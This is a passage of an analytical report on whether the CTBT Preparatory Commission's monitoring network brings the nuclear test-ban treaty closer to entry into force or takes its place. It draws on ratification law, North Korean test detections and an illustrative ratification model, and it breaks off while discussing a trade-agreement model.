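# Whether technical bodies set up before a treaty advance binding agreements or replace them

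## Verification bodies that work before a treaty is in force

Treaties that limit weapons or other dangerous activities usually include a way to check that their members comply. Checking normally begins once the treaty is in force, but governments occasionally set up the body that will do it first. A pre-treaty technical body is an expert or verification body that works before the binding agreement it is meant to serve is in force, whether or not states have signed a text.

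The best-known example is the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which has monitored the world for nuclear explosions since the late 1990s. The 1996 treaty would ban all such explosions but is still not in force. Opinions differ on how the Commission's work has affected the treaty's prospects. Some argue that a working body builds trust and brings ratification closer. Critics respond that it can become a permanent substitute for the treaty, because governments that already have the monitoring they wanted grow less willing to conclude or ratify a binding agreement. Others doubt that the body has much effect on ratification either way.

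### From an agreed text to a binding treaty

Adopting a treaty settles its wording but does not bind any state to it. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, recounts how the nuclear test ban treaty was adopted. Negotiators in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that decides by consensus, ended their talks on 9 August 1996 without unanimity, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text by vote a month later.

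A state next signs the treaty, which formally endorses the text but does not yet consent to its full terms. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a signatory must immediately refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. How far that duty reaches is open to argument. Robert Floyd, the Commission's executive secretary, took a strong view in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a November 2026 interview with Elena Chernenko of the Russian newspaper Kommersant. He said that 188 states have already committed themselves not to test by signing. But the ban in Article I, as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), applies only to "each State Party", and a signatory must take a further step to become a party.

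Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. It then deposits a document with the treaty's official keeper, who for the test ban is the UN Secretary-General.

A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. Each treaty sets its own conditions for this. Many require a certain number of ratifications, and some also require ratification by particular states. The High Seas Treaty, on marine life beyond national waters, followed the usual sequence. States adopted it in June 2023, Nigeria signed in May 2024, and the treaty entered into force in January 2026 without Nigeria, which deposited its ratification that November. "Now we are a party, not just a signatory," an official said in allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty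 Ratification Instrument to UN*. The test-ban treaty, by contrast, cannot enter into force until all 44 named states, the Annex 2 states, have ratified it. A state whose ratification a treaty needs and lacks is called a hold-out state.

Provisional application is a legal agreement to treat all or part of a treaty as binding before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. According to the United Nations, European states agreed in Madrid in 2009 to provisionally apply parts of a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. United Nations guidance on treaties explains that a state can normally end provisional application at any time, whereas a state that has ratified a treaty must follow its rules on withdrawal.

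The lawyers who drafted Article 25 saw that a provisional arrangement might drag on. In 1956 Gerald Fitzmaurice, then in charge of the draft at the UN's International Law Commission, proposed that provisional duties lapse if entry into force was "unreasonably delayed" or clearly no longer probable. In 1962 his successor, Humphrey Waldock, suggested letting any party leave on six months' notice after such a delay. Several members had doubts and Waldock withdrew the clause, according to the United Nations' *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2013). The article now in force sets no time limit.

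Provisional operation means running a treaty's verification system before the treaty enters into force, without putting the treaty's binding duties into effect. The Commission already records data at its stations and has analysts report on them, but this work does not bind any state to the ban in Article I.

### Three kinds of body

Verification bodies that work before a treaty is in force start at different stages of the diplomacy. Governments can convene an expert group before negotiations open to find out whether anyone could verify a ban and with what equipment. For the test ban, the Conference on Disarmament had the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked on the exchange of seismic data for years before negotiators had a text. A preparatory commission starts after signature, and its job is to carry out a finished text that all its members have endorsed.

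The remaining possibility is a standing technical body with no treaty text in prospect. It measures or assesses something that governments may later want to regulate, and it has to justify its budget by that work alone. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, was close to this when it was created in 1988, before formal talks on a climate treaty had begun.

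One type of body can develop into another. When the signatories set up the Commission, they instructed it to take over the tests that the Group of Scientific Experts had begun and to arrange an uninterrupted transition to the permanent network. Still, lessons from one type may not apply to another. An expert group cannot make governments slower to ratify a treaty that has not been written, and a preparatory commission is set up too late to improve the treaty's text.

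### The Commission and the state of the treaty

The signatories created the Commission in New York on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature. They acted early because the treaty provides for a permanent organization whose verification system must be ready on the day the treaty enters into force, and a worldwide network takes years to build. The Commission's secretariat opened in Vienna on 17 March 1997.

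The Preparatory Commission's main task is the International Monitoring System, which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. The stations detect ground vibrations, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive traces. A data centre in Vienna processes their data. In this report, "the monitoring network" means the stations, laboratories and data centre together. About 80% of the budget goes to verification, according to *The Preparatory Commission*, which the Commission publishes under the name CTBTO, the initials of the future organization.

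The Commission may write manuals, train inspectors and buy equipment for on-site inspections, but no inspection can take place until the treaty is in force. Until then, it holds practice inspections. In November 2026, about 250 experts with some 150 tonnes of equipment investigated a fictional nuclear test in Namibia, the third such exercise after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014 (Africanews, *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires*, 2026).

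Three provisions of the CTBTO's founding document, *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), bear directly on the dispute over whether technical bodies replace binding agreements. The first gives the Commission a modest role in ratification, which is to "follow the ratification process" and give signatories legal and technical advice if they ask for it. The Commission now describes its role more broadly on its website, where it lists promoting signature and ratification among its major duties.

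Second, membership depends on signature alone. Every signatory has a seat on the Commission, owes a share of its costs and has access to its data. Russia kept its place after revoking its ratification in 2023, and the last of the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory went into service that December. A government therefore doesn't need to ratify the treaty to get the monitoring.

The Commission has no fixed end date. It continues until the treaty's members have held their first conference, which cannot happen before the treaty enters into force. If the treaty never does, nothing in the resolution ends the Commission.

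*Navigating the CTBTO*, by Mayhew and Höfter, describes a dispute among signatories over how well to maintain ageing stations while the network is provisional. Some argue that the network exists only to qualify for later service, so full maintenance can wait for the treaty. Others reply that neglect now will mean much higher costs at entry into force, and that the data are already valuable. Meanwhile, the technical working group is drawing up maintenance needs for 2026 to 2048.

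Tonga is the latest state to join. The Commission announced Tonga's ratification on 7 July 2026 in CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). The full announcement, which LiveNews.co.nz (2026) reprinted under the same title, reported 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, with 307 of the 337 facilities certified. Kommersant's short explainer, *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, gave the same signature and ratification totals in November. That month, Floyd expected one more ratification by the end of the year or early in 2027.

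Of the 44 Annex 2 states, 35 have ratified. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* lists the other nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia has revoked its ratification. (Nine signatories have not ratified, but that group consists of six of these hold-outs and three states outside Annex 2.) The most recent Annex 2 ratification was Indonesia's, on 6 February 2012, according to Global Issues' *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty* (2021). In a September 2025 declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the hold-outs.

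### What would have happened otherwise

Whether a body like the Commission "works" is at least three separate questions, and answering each requires a comparison with a world in which the body did not exist.

The Commission provides no evidence on whether a technical body helps governments negotiate a treaty text, because the text was finished before the Commission existed. The Group of Scientific Experts may be evidence that such a body helps, but only if the talks of the 1990s would have gone worse without its earlier work. The fact that the talks ended in a treaty does not show whether they would have.

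The Commission's record bears most on whether a body helps a signed text get ratified, but this is also where a raw count of ratifications misleads most easily. In its announcement of Tonga's ratification, the Commission credits years of engagement, including a visit by Floyd in May 2025 and several later meetings. But Tonga also belongs to the South Pacific's nuclear-free zone, which already prohibits nuclear testing in its members' territories. The engagement may have helped a small administration finish its paperwork sooner, or Tonga might have ratified that year anyway. Even if the engagement did matter, it was diplomacy, and its success would be little evidence about the effect of seismometers. Similarly, no Annex 2 state has ratified since 2012 while the network has kept growing, but this doesn't show that the network reduced the pressure to ratify, because the hold-outs may have had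 reasons that no monitoring body could change.

Even if the body leads to neither a treaty text nor a ratification, it might still be worth its cost for the warnings it gives and the tests it deters. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since. But the Commission can take credit only for preventing tests that governments would have carried out without its monitoring, and that monitoring has to be compared with what states could have done with their own instruments.

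A simple comparison of treaties with and without interim bodies is biased in two ways, because governments do not create or keep these bodies at random. Governments are more likely to pay for one when they already want the treaty, which makes interim bodies look effective. They keep one running for decades only when the treaty is stalled, which makes long-lived bodies look harmful.

### The ratification condition

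A little arithmetic helps to keep the competing arguments apart. The ratification condition below is an illustration and not a finding. Nobody has measured its terms, and the numbers are invented. A state ratifies when

p(qV − I) + r > c

where

- V is the value to that state of the treaty in force with working verification;
- q is its confidence, from 0 to 1, that verification works;
- I is the value of what it already gets from the interim body;
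- p is the chance that its own ratification brings the treaty into force;
- r is the direct reward for ratifying, such as diplomatic credit;
- c is the political cost.

The subtraction of I reflects that the state gains from entry into force the difference between the full treaty and what it had before. V already includes the monitoring, because the Commission hands its assets to the permanent organization at the first conference of the treaty's members.

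The first case is a state with no interim body to draw on, so I = 0, with V = 10, q = 0.3, p = 1, r = 0 and c = 4. Because p = 1, this is the last state that must ratify before the treaty enters into force. The left side is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than 4, so the state does not ratify. Doubt about verification is the obstacle, since the state would ratify if q rose above 0.4 and nothing else changed.

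The data from an interim body's stations raise I, and years of watching the stations perform may also raise q. The body makes ratification more attractive only if the rise in q, multiplied by V, is larger than I. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics is about which is larger.

A state outside Annex 2 cannot bring the treaty into force by ratifying it, so p is zero, the bracketed term drops out, and the condition becomes r > c. This applies to 144 of the 179 ratifications, including Tonga's. By this reasoning, those states ratified because the reward outweighed the cost, so their number is not evidence that the network raised anyone's confidence in verification. Such evidence would have to come from the 44 states in Annex 2.

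The condition is crude. It treats a state as a single decision-maker, but a president may want a treaty that a legislature rejects. It also assumes that V is positive. V may be negative for a government that wants to keep the option of testing, and then better verification makes ratification less attractive because it makes cheating harder.

The same choice now arises for artificial intelligence, because some have proposed building the means to verify limits on AI before any treaty sets them. Unlike the Commission in 1996, a body created this way would start without a signed treaty.

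## The case that a working body brings a treaty closer

A government that would accept a ban on nuclear tests may still hold back because it doubts that anyone could catch a rival cheating. Supporters of the Commission want to build the monitoring first and let governments watch it work. Robert Floyd, the Commission's executive secretary, wrote in *Less Testing Was a Choice. So Is the Future* (2026) that the monitoring system "gives the world a way to check" and called science "the antidote to suspicion". He also asked the nine hold-outs to ratify without delay. In his *Article XIV Conference Speech* (2025), he attributed the treaty's success to "a happy marriage between diplomacy and science", though he conceded that entry into force "still eludes us".

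Tibor Tóth, an earlier executive secretary, put more emphasis on who gets the data. In UNIDIR's *CTBT* (2006), a journal issue from the UN's disarmament research institute, he called the arrangement "very democratic". Every signatory has the same access, whatever its size or wealth, and the member states judge for themselves what an event was. A country with few instruments of its own would otherwise depend on what a larger one chose to tell it. Michael Krepon, an American arms control analyst, similarly wrote in 2011 that parts of the world distrust US claims about other countries' weapons, so shared data can clear up errors and expose deceit.

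Scientists have also disputed Washington's interpretations of seismic data. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said it suspected that Soviet tests exceeded an agreed limit of 150 kilotons, because their signals were stronger than those of known American tests. Seismologists suspected that geology explained the difference. The ground under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan is old and cold and carries seismic waves well, whereas the hot mantle under Nevada weakens them. According to AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019), joint measurements at both sites later confirmed the seismologists' method of correcting for this.

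In *Resolution 2310* (2016), the UN Security Council endorsed much of the supporters' view. It recognised that "even absent entry into force", the monitoring and analysis contribute to regional stability as "a significant confidence-building measure". A confidence-building measure reassures states about one another's conduct, usually without binding them to a new limit.

### Detecting North Korea's tests

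North Korea is the only state known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century, and the network detected all six of its declared tests. The station counts below come from CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* and another CTBTO page on the same tests. The yields come from Voytan, Lay and colleagues' *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests*, which also collects estimates published by others. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

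| Test | Network stations that recorded it | Preferred yield (kilotons) | Range of earlier estimates (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 22 | 1.4 | 0.5–2.0 |
| 25 May 2009 | 61 | 5.0 | 1.0–10.5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 96 (94 seismic, 2 infrasound) | 13.2 | 7.5–32.5 |
| 6 January 2016 | detected, no count given | 11.2 | 2–24.4 |
| 9 September 2016 | detected, no count given | 18.8 | 3–115 |
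| 3 September 2017 | more than 100 | 250 | 30–300 |

The network was only about 60% complete at the time of the first test. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, 99 seismic stations were operating, and 22 of them detected the explosion, which was perhaps a tenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In a statement carried in Scoop's *CTBTO Vs. System To Monitor Nuclear Test Ban*, the Commission concluded that the system "proved its worth".

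*Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017), a study of the seismic records, attributes the rise from 22 stations to 61 and then 96 both to the growing size of the explosions and to having more stations in operation. CTBTO presents the rise as the result of having more stations.

The yields are much less certain than the detections, and no outsider has measured one directly. Voytan and colleagues worked out the tests' relative sizes by matching waveforms from pairs of tests, then scaled the results to a model-derived baseline of 18.8 kilotons for the September 2016 test. Steven Gibbons, a geophysicist at the Norwegian institute NORSAR who was not involved in the study, told AGU that the ratios between the tests were quite accurate. The recordings came from a research archive with data from more than 2,500 stations for the 2017 test, whereas the Commission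 plans 321 stations of all types. So for explosions this large, outside scientists could have established a good deal without the Commission.

Seismic waves can show that there was an explosion but not that it was nuclear. Scientists agree that only radioactive material proves that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test*. Two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 km away, detected traces of the radioactive gas xenon-133. Stations at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia also detected radioactive xenon around 55 days after the 2013 test, according to CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test*.

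In 2009 no station in the network detected any radioactive trace, although the explosion was larger than the first and about 75% of the network was running. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that North Korea contained more than 99.9% of the radioactive material. North Korea may have learned how to do this from its first test or from American experience, or it may have been lucky. According to the same report, the event could also have been a large conventional explosion set off to imitate a nuclear one.

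North Korea had announced the test, so the gap mattered little. If it had denied testing, the obvious next step would have been an inspection, which can't happen until the treaty enters into force. Supporters can argue that this wait helps the treaty. In the same UNIDIR issue, Nancy Gallagher, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, opposed a proposal to put the treaty into force early among the states that had already ratified it. She wrote that holding back the full verification system until the real entry into force gives governments a reason to keep working on ratification. On this reasoning, the Commission helps most by proving that the stations work while leaving inspections until the treaty is in force.

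The network's record on North Korea can change a hold-out's mind only if that government treats six announced tests as evidence about hidden ones. A cheat would choose a smaller explosion and try harder to hide it. In his *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025), Floyd said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". He made a more modest claim in his 2026 article, that the network can detect an explosion of 500 tonnes, about 3% of the Hiroshima yield. The treaty bans explosions of every size, so a government worried about tests well below 500 tonnes learns little from the detection of a 250-kiloton one.

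Monitoring can also clear a country that is wrongly suspected. After earth tremors in northern Iran in 2024, rumours of a nuclear test spread around the world. Floyd told the 2025 conference that the Commission's data had shown that the tremors were natural. Such evidence should reassure a government that fears false accusations more than cheating by others.

### Experts, equipment and supporters at home

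Supporters also expect trust to grow among the people who oversee the system. Working Group B, the Commission's technical committee, usually meets twice a year for about ten days. Mayhew and Höfter describe large delegations, mostly technical experts who travel to Vienna for the meetings. The delegates review how the stations perform, work through draft manuals and advise on inspection equipment. The committee aims for consensus, so specialists from rival states have to agree on what counts as a working system. After a nuclear test, the Commission can also meet at short notice to discuss the test using its own data.

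This helps ratification only if the experts' confidence reaches the ministers and legislators who decide. At the September 2025 conference on entry into force, Israel complained that other countries in the Middle East were making too little progress on their stations and that some stations supplied no data. It also accused Iran of obstructing the Commission, and Iran condemned the allegations (Bjertén, 2025, *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*). Both countries have been entitled to sit on Working Group B since the 1990s, yet the monitoring still became part of their quarrel. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, so they have no seat. Floyd says the organization keeps up meaningful engagement with all nine hold-outs (Akhmetkali, *Nuclear Test Ban Body Maintains Meaningful Engagement with Holdout States*), but these three cannot share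 in the work as members.

The Commission can also reduce the practical burden of ratifying in advance. It trains staff for national data centres, which receive and interpret the network's data for each government, and runs a support programme for technical experts, with particular attention to developing countries. A state that already has a station, a data centre and people who know the rules has less left to do when it ratifies. This probably matters most to small administrations. It matters much less to the United States, which has what Krepon called "a world-class monitoring system" of its own. The main drawback of ratifying for the United States is giving up the option to test.

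The network has also attracted users who might otherwise take no interest in a test ban. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the Commission asked its secretariat to explore using the network's data for tsunami warnings, and researchers use the data to study earthquakes and volcanoes. Supporters hope that these users will press their governments to ratify. But a tsunami centre that already receives the data has little reason to lobby for the treaty, though it does have a reason to defend the network's budget. Germany told the 2025 conference that the network is a "smoke detector" whose warnings benefit both signatories and non-signatories. Since countries benefit without joining the treaty, this is a much stronger argument for funding the network than for ratifying.

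Broad public support may not be enough to get a treaty ratified. Gallagher writes that American voters of both parties overwhelmingly favoured ratification in 1999. But a small group of opposing senators secured a quick vote before the Clinton administration could assemble its case, and the Senate rejected the treaty.

### Making refusal costly

Finally, supporters argue that shared monitoring helps make nuclear testing disreputable, because governments that can all see the same evidence of a test can condemn it together. They hope that states that refuse to ratify will come to share this disapproval. The European Leadership Network (2025), a security think tank, credits the Commission's monitoring with strengthening the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons, though it adds that the treaty "remains in limbo".

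The Security Council tried to apply that pressure in Resolution 2310. It urged the eight Annex 2 states that had not yet ratified to do so without further delay. It also asked all states to maintain their moratoria, the voluntary halts to testing that several nuclear powers have declared, while stressing that these lack "the same permanent and legally binding effect" as the treaty in force. The resolution noted a joint statement by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States that a nuclear test would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Signatories must refrain from acts that would do so, so the five had in effect accepted that their signatures already ruled out testing.

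The vote also suggests that agreeing required very little of these governments. The United States introduced the resolution and Israel was among its 42 co-sponsors, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Backs CTBT* (2016). The United Nations' *Adopting Resolution 2310 (2016), Security Council Calls for Early Entry into Force* (2016) reports that the Council adopted it by 14 votes to none, with only Egypt abstaining, so China must have voted in favour. All three countries therefore backed a text that urged them to ratify, but none has done so in the ten years since.

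The resolution also met resistance in Washington, where Republicans in both chambers of Congress introduced bills in the week of the vote to end American funding for the Commission if the Council imposed binding measures on the United States (Schneidmiller, 2016, *U.N. Security Council Adopts Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Resolution*). The norm against testing looks strong, since only North Korea has broken it this century. There is much less evidence that governments face consequences for failing to ratify.

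### What a rise in confidence does to the ratification condition

Each of these effects changes a term in the ratification condition, p(qV − I) + r > c. Proof of detection and contact between experts raise q, the state's confidence that verification works. Training and supporters at home lower c, the political cost. A norm against refusing raises r, because a state that ratifies avoids criticism for refusing.

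In the earlier example, with V = 10, c = 4, p = 1 and both I and r at zero, a q of 0.3 was too low for the state to ratify. If q rises to 0.9 through years of watching the stations and nothing else changes, the left side becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, which exceeds 4, so the state ratifies.

In this example, a state with a political cost of 12 would refuse even if verification were perfect, because q cannot exceed 1 and the left side therefore cannot exceed 10. A norm could succeed without any change in confidence, since any r above 1 is enough with q still at 0.3.

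This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else changes. The assumption keeps I at zero, although the stations' data would raise I too. It also treats this state as the last one missing, but the test ban still lacks nine states.

### Whether verification is the real objection

A rise in q can lead a state to ratify only if concerns about verification are holding it back. Israel comes closest to this case. Bjertén reports that Israel told the 2025 conference that a robust verification system in the Middle East was one of its main considerations before ratifying. But Israel also said its decision would depend on the overall situation in the region. And the Commission cannot fill the gaps in the region's coverage alone, because it needs neighbouring governments to host stations and send data.

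Better seismometers would not address Egypt's objections. At the same conference, Egypt said that calls for the test ban to enter into force were not viable unless every state joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear powers met their duty to disarm under it.

If the supporters are right, ratifications should follow technical milestones, such as the network's first detection in 2006. Only two Annex 2 states ratified in the ten years after that detection. Timing alone would prove little, though, because the network has grown for most of its life, so almost any ratification comes soon after some milestone. The evidence would be better if a government that had named verification as its obstacle later cited the network's performance as its reason for ratifying.

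Stated doubts about verification may also be pretexts. Gallagher describes how American opponents of a test ban in the 1950s raised one verification problem after another to avoid a public debate about whether more testing would help deterrence. One of President Eisenhower's arms control advisers compared them to a child who puts off bedtime by asking for water and then for the bathroom. The result was the partial ban of 1963, which left underground testing unlimited. If today's doubts are also pretexts, opponents will respond to the solution of one technical problem by raising another.

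Supporters can reply that a pretext is still worth removing. Opponents of a test ban in the 1950s presumably argued about verification because it was easier than defending more nuclear tests in public. Without the technical excuse, a government must either ratify or give voters and allies its real reason, which makes refusing harder.

The reply works only where a government is embarrassed by its real reason. Egypt states its reasons openly. Floyd himself warned in August 2026 that some governments were speaking more openly than they had in years about testing again, and a government willing to do that has little need to use doubts about verification as an excuse.

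## The case that a working body takes the treaty's place

The opposing worry is that an interim body weakens demand for the treaty it was meant to serve. The strongest version of the argument is that the Commission gives governments most of what they wanted from the treaty and requires little more than a share of its budget in return, so they lose almost nothing by delaying. Each improvement to the network makes the treaty less urgent, and an arrangement meant to be temporary lasts because it works well.

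### Who has voiced the worry

Published warnings against treating interim measures as a substitute for the treaty are mostly not about the Commission. In a 2018 speech, for example, UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the voluntary moratoria on testing, then said of them that "no ad hoc measure can replace a global, legally binding ban on nuclear-testing". Carlson (2019), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, quotes the speech and raises a related question.

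John Carlson, who ran Australia's nuclear safeguards office for 21 years, asks whether bringing the treaty into force without waiting for every hold-out would put more or less pressure on the states left outside. He leaves the question open, but an earlier argument by Nancy Gallagher, in a 2006 issue of UNIDIR's journal, suggests it would put less. She objected that if the treaty took effect only among the states that had ratified it, an American ally could request an inspection of Russia's test site while nobody could inspect the American one. She thought this would give Washington a new incentive to stay out. A similar objection applies to the Commission, because access to data is no longer a reason to ratify if a hold-out can have the data without ratifying.

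Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador during the treaty talks, calls the interim moratoria "a de facto CTBT" (Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty) in her essay in the same issue. She argues that a moratorium imposes the same restraint as the treaty, because both rule out explosive tests. With current technology, other countries would probably detect a secret test, and a state that broke its moratorium would face much the same reaction as one that broke the treaty. The treaty is also not truly permanent, since any party may withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. She also considers a moratorium fairer, because the treaty still allows non-explosive tests, which mainly help countries with advanced nuclear technology.

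Ghose accepts that a moratorium can't provide the verification that gives every state confidence. Her essay is better evidence of how a hold-out state can come to see interim restraint as enough, because she neither warns that moratoria might keep the treaty from entering into force nor credits the Commission with making them sufficient. Her argument also depends on someone having instruments that can detect a secret test.

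The objection that bears most directly on the Commission arose in 2011 over its name. In Arms Control Wonk's *Securing Valuable Global Services* (2011), Michael Krepon proposed removing "Preparatory" from the Commission's title and "Provisional" from its secretariat's, to show that the monitoring was permanent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Language Matters* (2011) reports the objection that this would be like accepting that the treaty might never enter into force. Krepon conceded that such steps were a poor substitute for entry into force, but replied that the objectors could not persuade enough Republican senators, or the other hold-outs, to accept the treaty. The Center sided with him and argued that a more firmly established institution would strengthen the case for the treaty.

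Supporters of the treaty sometimes provide evidence for the critics' case. A briefing from early in President Obama's second term, published by the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018), cites the Commission's 180-odd members and describes the treaty as more strongly embedded than some treaties already in force. If so, a government may reasonably ask what ratification would add.

### What a signatory already receives

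Whether a working body takes the treaty's place depends on what a state gets by signing without ratifying. CTBTO's *Membership Benefits* promises signatories all raw and processed data for free. It ties every practical benefit to signing and mentions ratification only in connection with the political benefit of joining like-minded countries.

The table lists these benefits alongside what only entry into force would add. The additions come mainly from Carlson's comparison of the treaty with the Commission's founding resolution, and the size of the Executive Council comes from the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*.

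| Subject | What a signatory already has | What entry into force would add |
|---|---|---|
| Information | All station data and the data centre's analyses | A permanent legal basis for the same service |
| Decisions | A seat on the Commission | A conference of the treaty's members and an Executive Council of 51 of them |
| Suspicious events | The means to judge an event for itself | A formal right to demand an explanation and request an on-site inspection |
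| Restraint on others | Moratoria and a disputed duty on signatories | A binding ban, with measures against violators |
| Skills and equipment | Training, help with a national data centre, and support for any stations it hosts | Little that is new |
| Civil uses | Data for tsunami warnings and for tracking radioactivity after nuclear accidents | Little that is new |

Signatories can already find out a great deal about what happened. The main thing they lack is the power to make another government explain itself, admit inspectors or answer for a violation. A government that mainly wants information therefore already has much of what the treaty would give it, while one that wants enforcement still lacks the most important part.

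According to the CTBTO, nobody anticipated the civil uses of its monitoring data when the treaty was negotiated in the mid-1990s. These uses make signing the treaty more valuable but add little to the case for ratifying it.

### How the interim could displace the treaty

The United States is the clearest example of a state taking the benefits without accepting the obligation. In August 2001, President George W. Bush decided to pay most of the American contribution to the Commission but withhold the portion for developing on-site inspections. As Gallagher explains in the UNIDIR issue, the Bush administration valued the monitoring because it helped detect foreign tests. It saw no point in preparing for inspections under a treaty it did not intend to ratify.

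The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear weapons policy, also ruled out asking the Senate to approve the treaty while promising continued support for the Commission, its stations and its data centre. Carlson reports an argument that the United States cannot keep receiving the data indefinitely while refusing to ratify, but so far it has not had to choose. The Commission may have made refusal more comfortable, but it can hardly have caused the Senate to reject the treaty in 1999, when the Commission was less than three years old and had barely begun to build its network.

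The Commission may also remove a source of pressure to bring the treaty into force. Without the Commission, governments that wanted worldwide monitoring would have needed the treaty in force to get it, and each North Korean test would have been a reason to hurry. Instead, each test showed that the existing arrangement could detect explosions.

Rebecca Johnson, then director of the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group in London, wrote in the UNIDIR issue that as the Chemical Weapons Convention's entry into force approached, fear of missing out on influential posts encouraged slow governments to ratify. The Commission weakens that incentive for the test ban treaty because it already gives signatories a seat and access to posts in Vienna. The treaty's own rules weaken the incentive more. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, which could start without latecomers, the test ban cannot enter into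 force until all 44 Annex 2 states ratify, so none of them risks being left behind.

Supporters of the treaty may shift their effort to protecting what they already have. Gallagher complained that many American supporters had grown passive because they believed the norm against testing gave them the treaty's main security benefits without the drawbacks and risks of ratification. She cited a 2004 poll in which 56% of respondents thought the United States already took part in the treaty, and blamed the testing moratorium for their complacency. The poll doesn't show that the moratorium caused the mistake, since many people may not follow arms control. But voters who think their country has joined are unlikely to press it to do so.

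Johnson described a more deliberate caution. In 2006 some supporters in Washington opposed a campaign for provisional application because it might remind Republicans how much they disliked the treaty. Officials at the Commission feared that such a move would make the United States cut off all its funding, about a fifth of the budget. Supporters with no Commission funding to lose could have taken that risk more easily.

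The secretariat's own interests point in the same direction, though they don't give it a reason to keep the treaty out of force. Much of the staff's work would presumably continue in the permanent organization, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that some countries might stop paying if they lost hope of entry into force. The secretariat therefore has good reason to keep that hope alive, but its position discourages a confrontation that might drive away a major contributor.

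Finally, taking part in the interim work lets governments show goodwill without ratifying. At the 2025 conference on entry into force, Egypt pointed to its support for the treaty's verification system and its regular attendance at these conferences, according to Bjertén. An article in The Diplomat (2017) cited China's growing technical cooperation with the Commission and two decades of strong political support. The Acronym Institute reported in 2003 that China had hinted it might ratify soon, but China still has not ratified. Such cooperation may be sincere, but it also gives a hold-out something to report at each conference, and other states find it harder to criticise a government that sends data and experts than one that stays away.

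### The effect of interim benefits on the ratification condition

In the ratification condition, p(qV − I) + r > c, I represents the services a state already receives. In the earlier example (V = 10, c = 4, p = 1, r = 0), increasing q from 0.3 to 0.9 raised the left side from 3 to 9 only because I stayed at zero.

Suppose the Commission's interim services are worth 6 to that state. The left side becomes 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3, which is less than 4, so the state does not ratify. It is exactly as far from ratifying as it was before the Commission existed, because the value of the services cancels the 6 gained from added confidence. The state ratifies only if I, the value of the interim services, is below 5.

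Whether I is that large depends on what the government wants. A state that cares mainly about information might put I at well over half of V in the table above. One that cares mainly about inspections and a binding ban would put it much lower, and for that state the rise in confidence could easily matter more.

I also differs among the hold-outs. The Commission's data add less for the United States, which has its own monitoring, and the three hold-outs that have not signed have no right to the data. The Commission could therefore most easily take the treaty's place for signatories with fewer instruments, probably Egypt and Iran more than China or Russia.

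The Commission's services reduce what a state would gain by ratifying partly because the Commission chose to provide them to every signatory. If only states that had ratified could receive the data, the same services would be a reward for ratifying.

### Two models of the same logic

Economists have modelled how a partial agreement can block a fuller one. In *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements* (1997), Philip Levy asks when a trade deal between two countries erodes support for a wider one. He assumes that each country decides by majority vote, which makes the voter in the middle decisive. Trade gives people a greater variety of goods but changes incomes, leaving some people worse off. A deal with a similar country can provide much of that variety while changing incomes little.

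In an example with invented numbers, the decisive voter values no deal at 0, a worldwide deal at 5 and a two-country deal at 7. If the government proposes the worldwide deal first, she accepts it. If it proposes the two-country deal first, she accepts that and then rejects the worldwide deal, because 5 is less than 7.

In Levy's model, a two-country deal can never lead voters to approve a worldwide deal they would otherwise have rejected. Voters approve the two-country deal only if it improves on what they had, and a worldwide deal must then improve on the two-country deal to win their approval.

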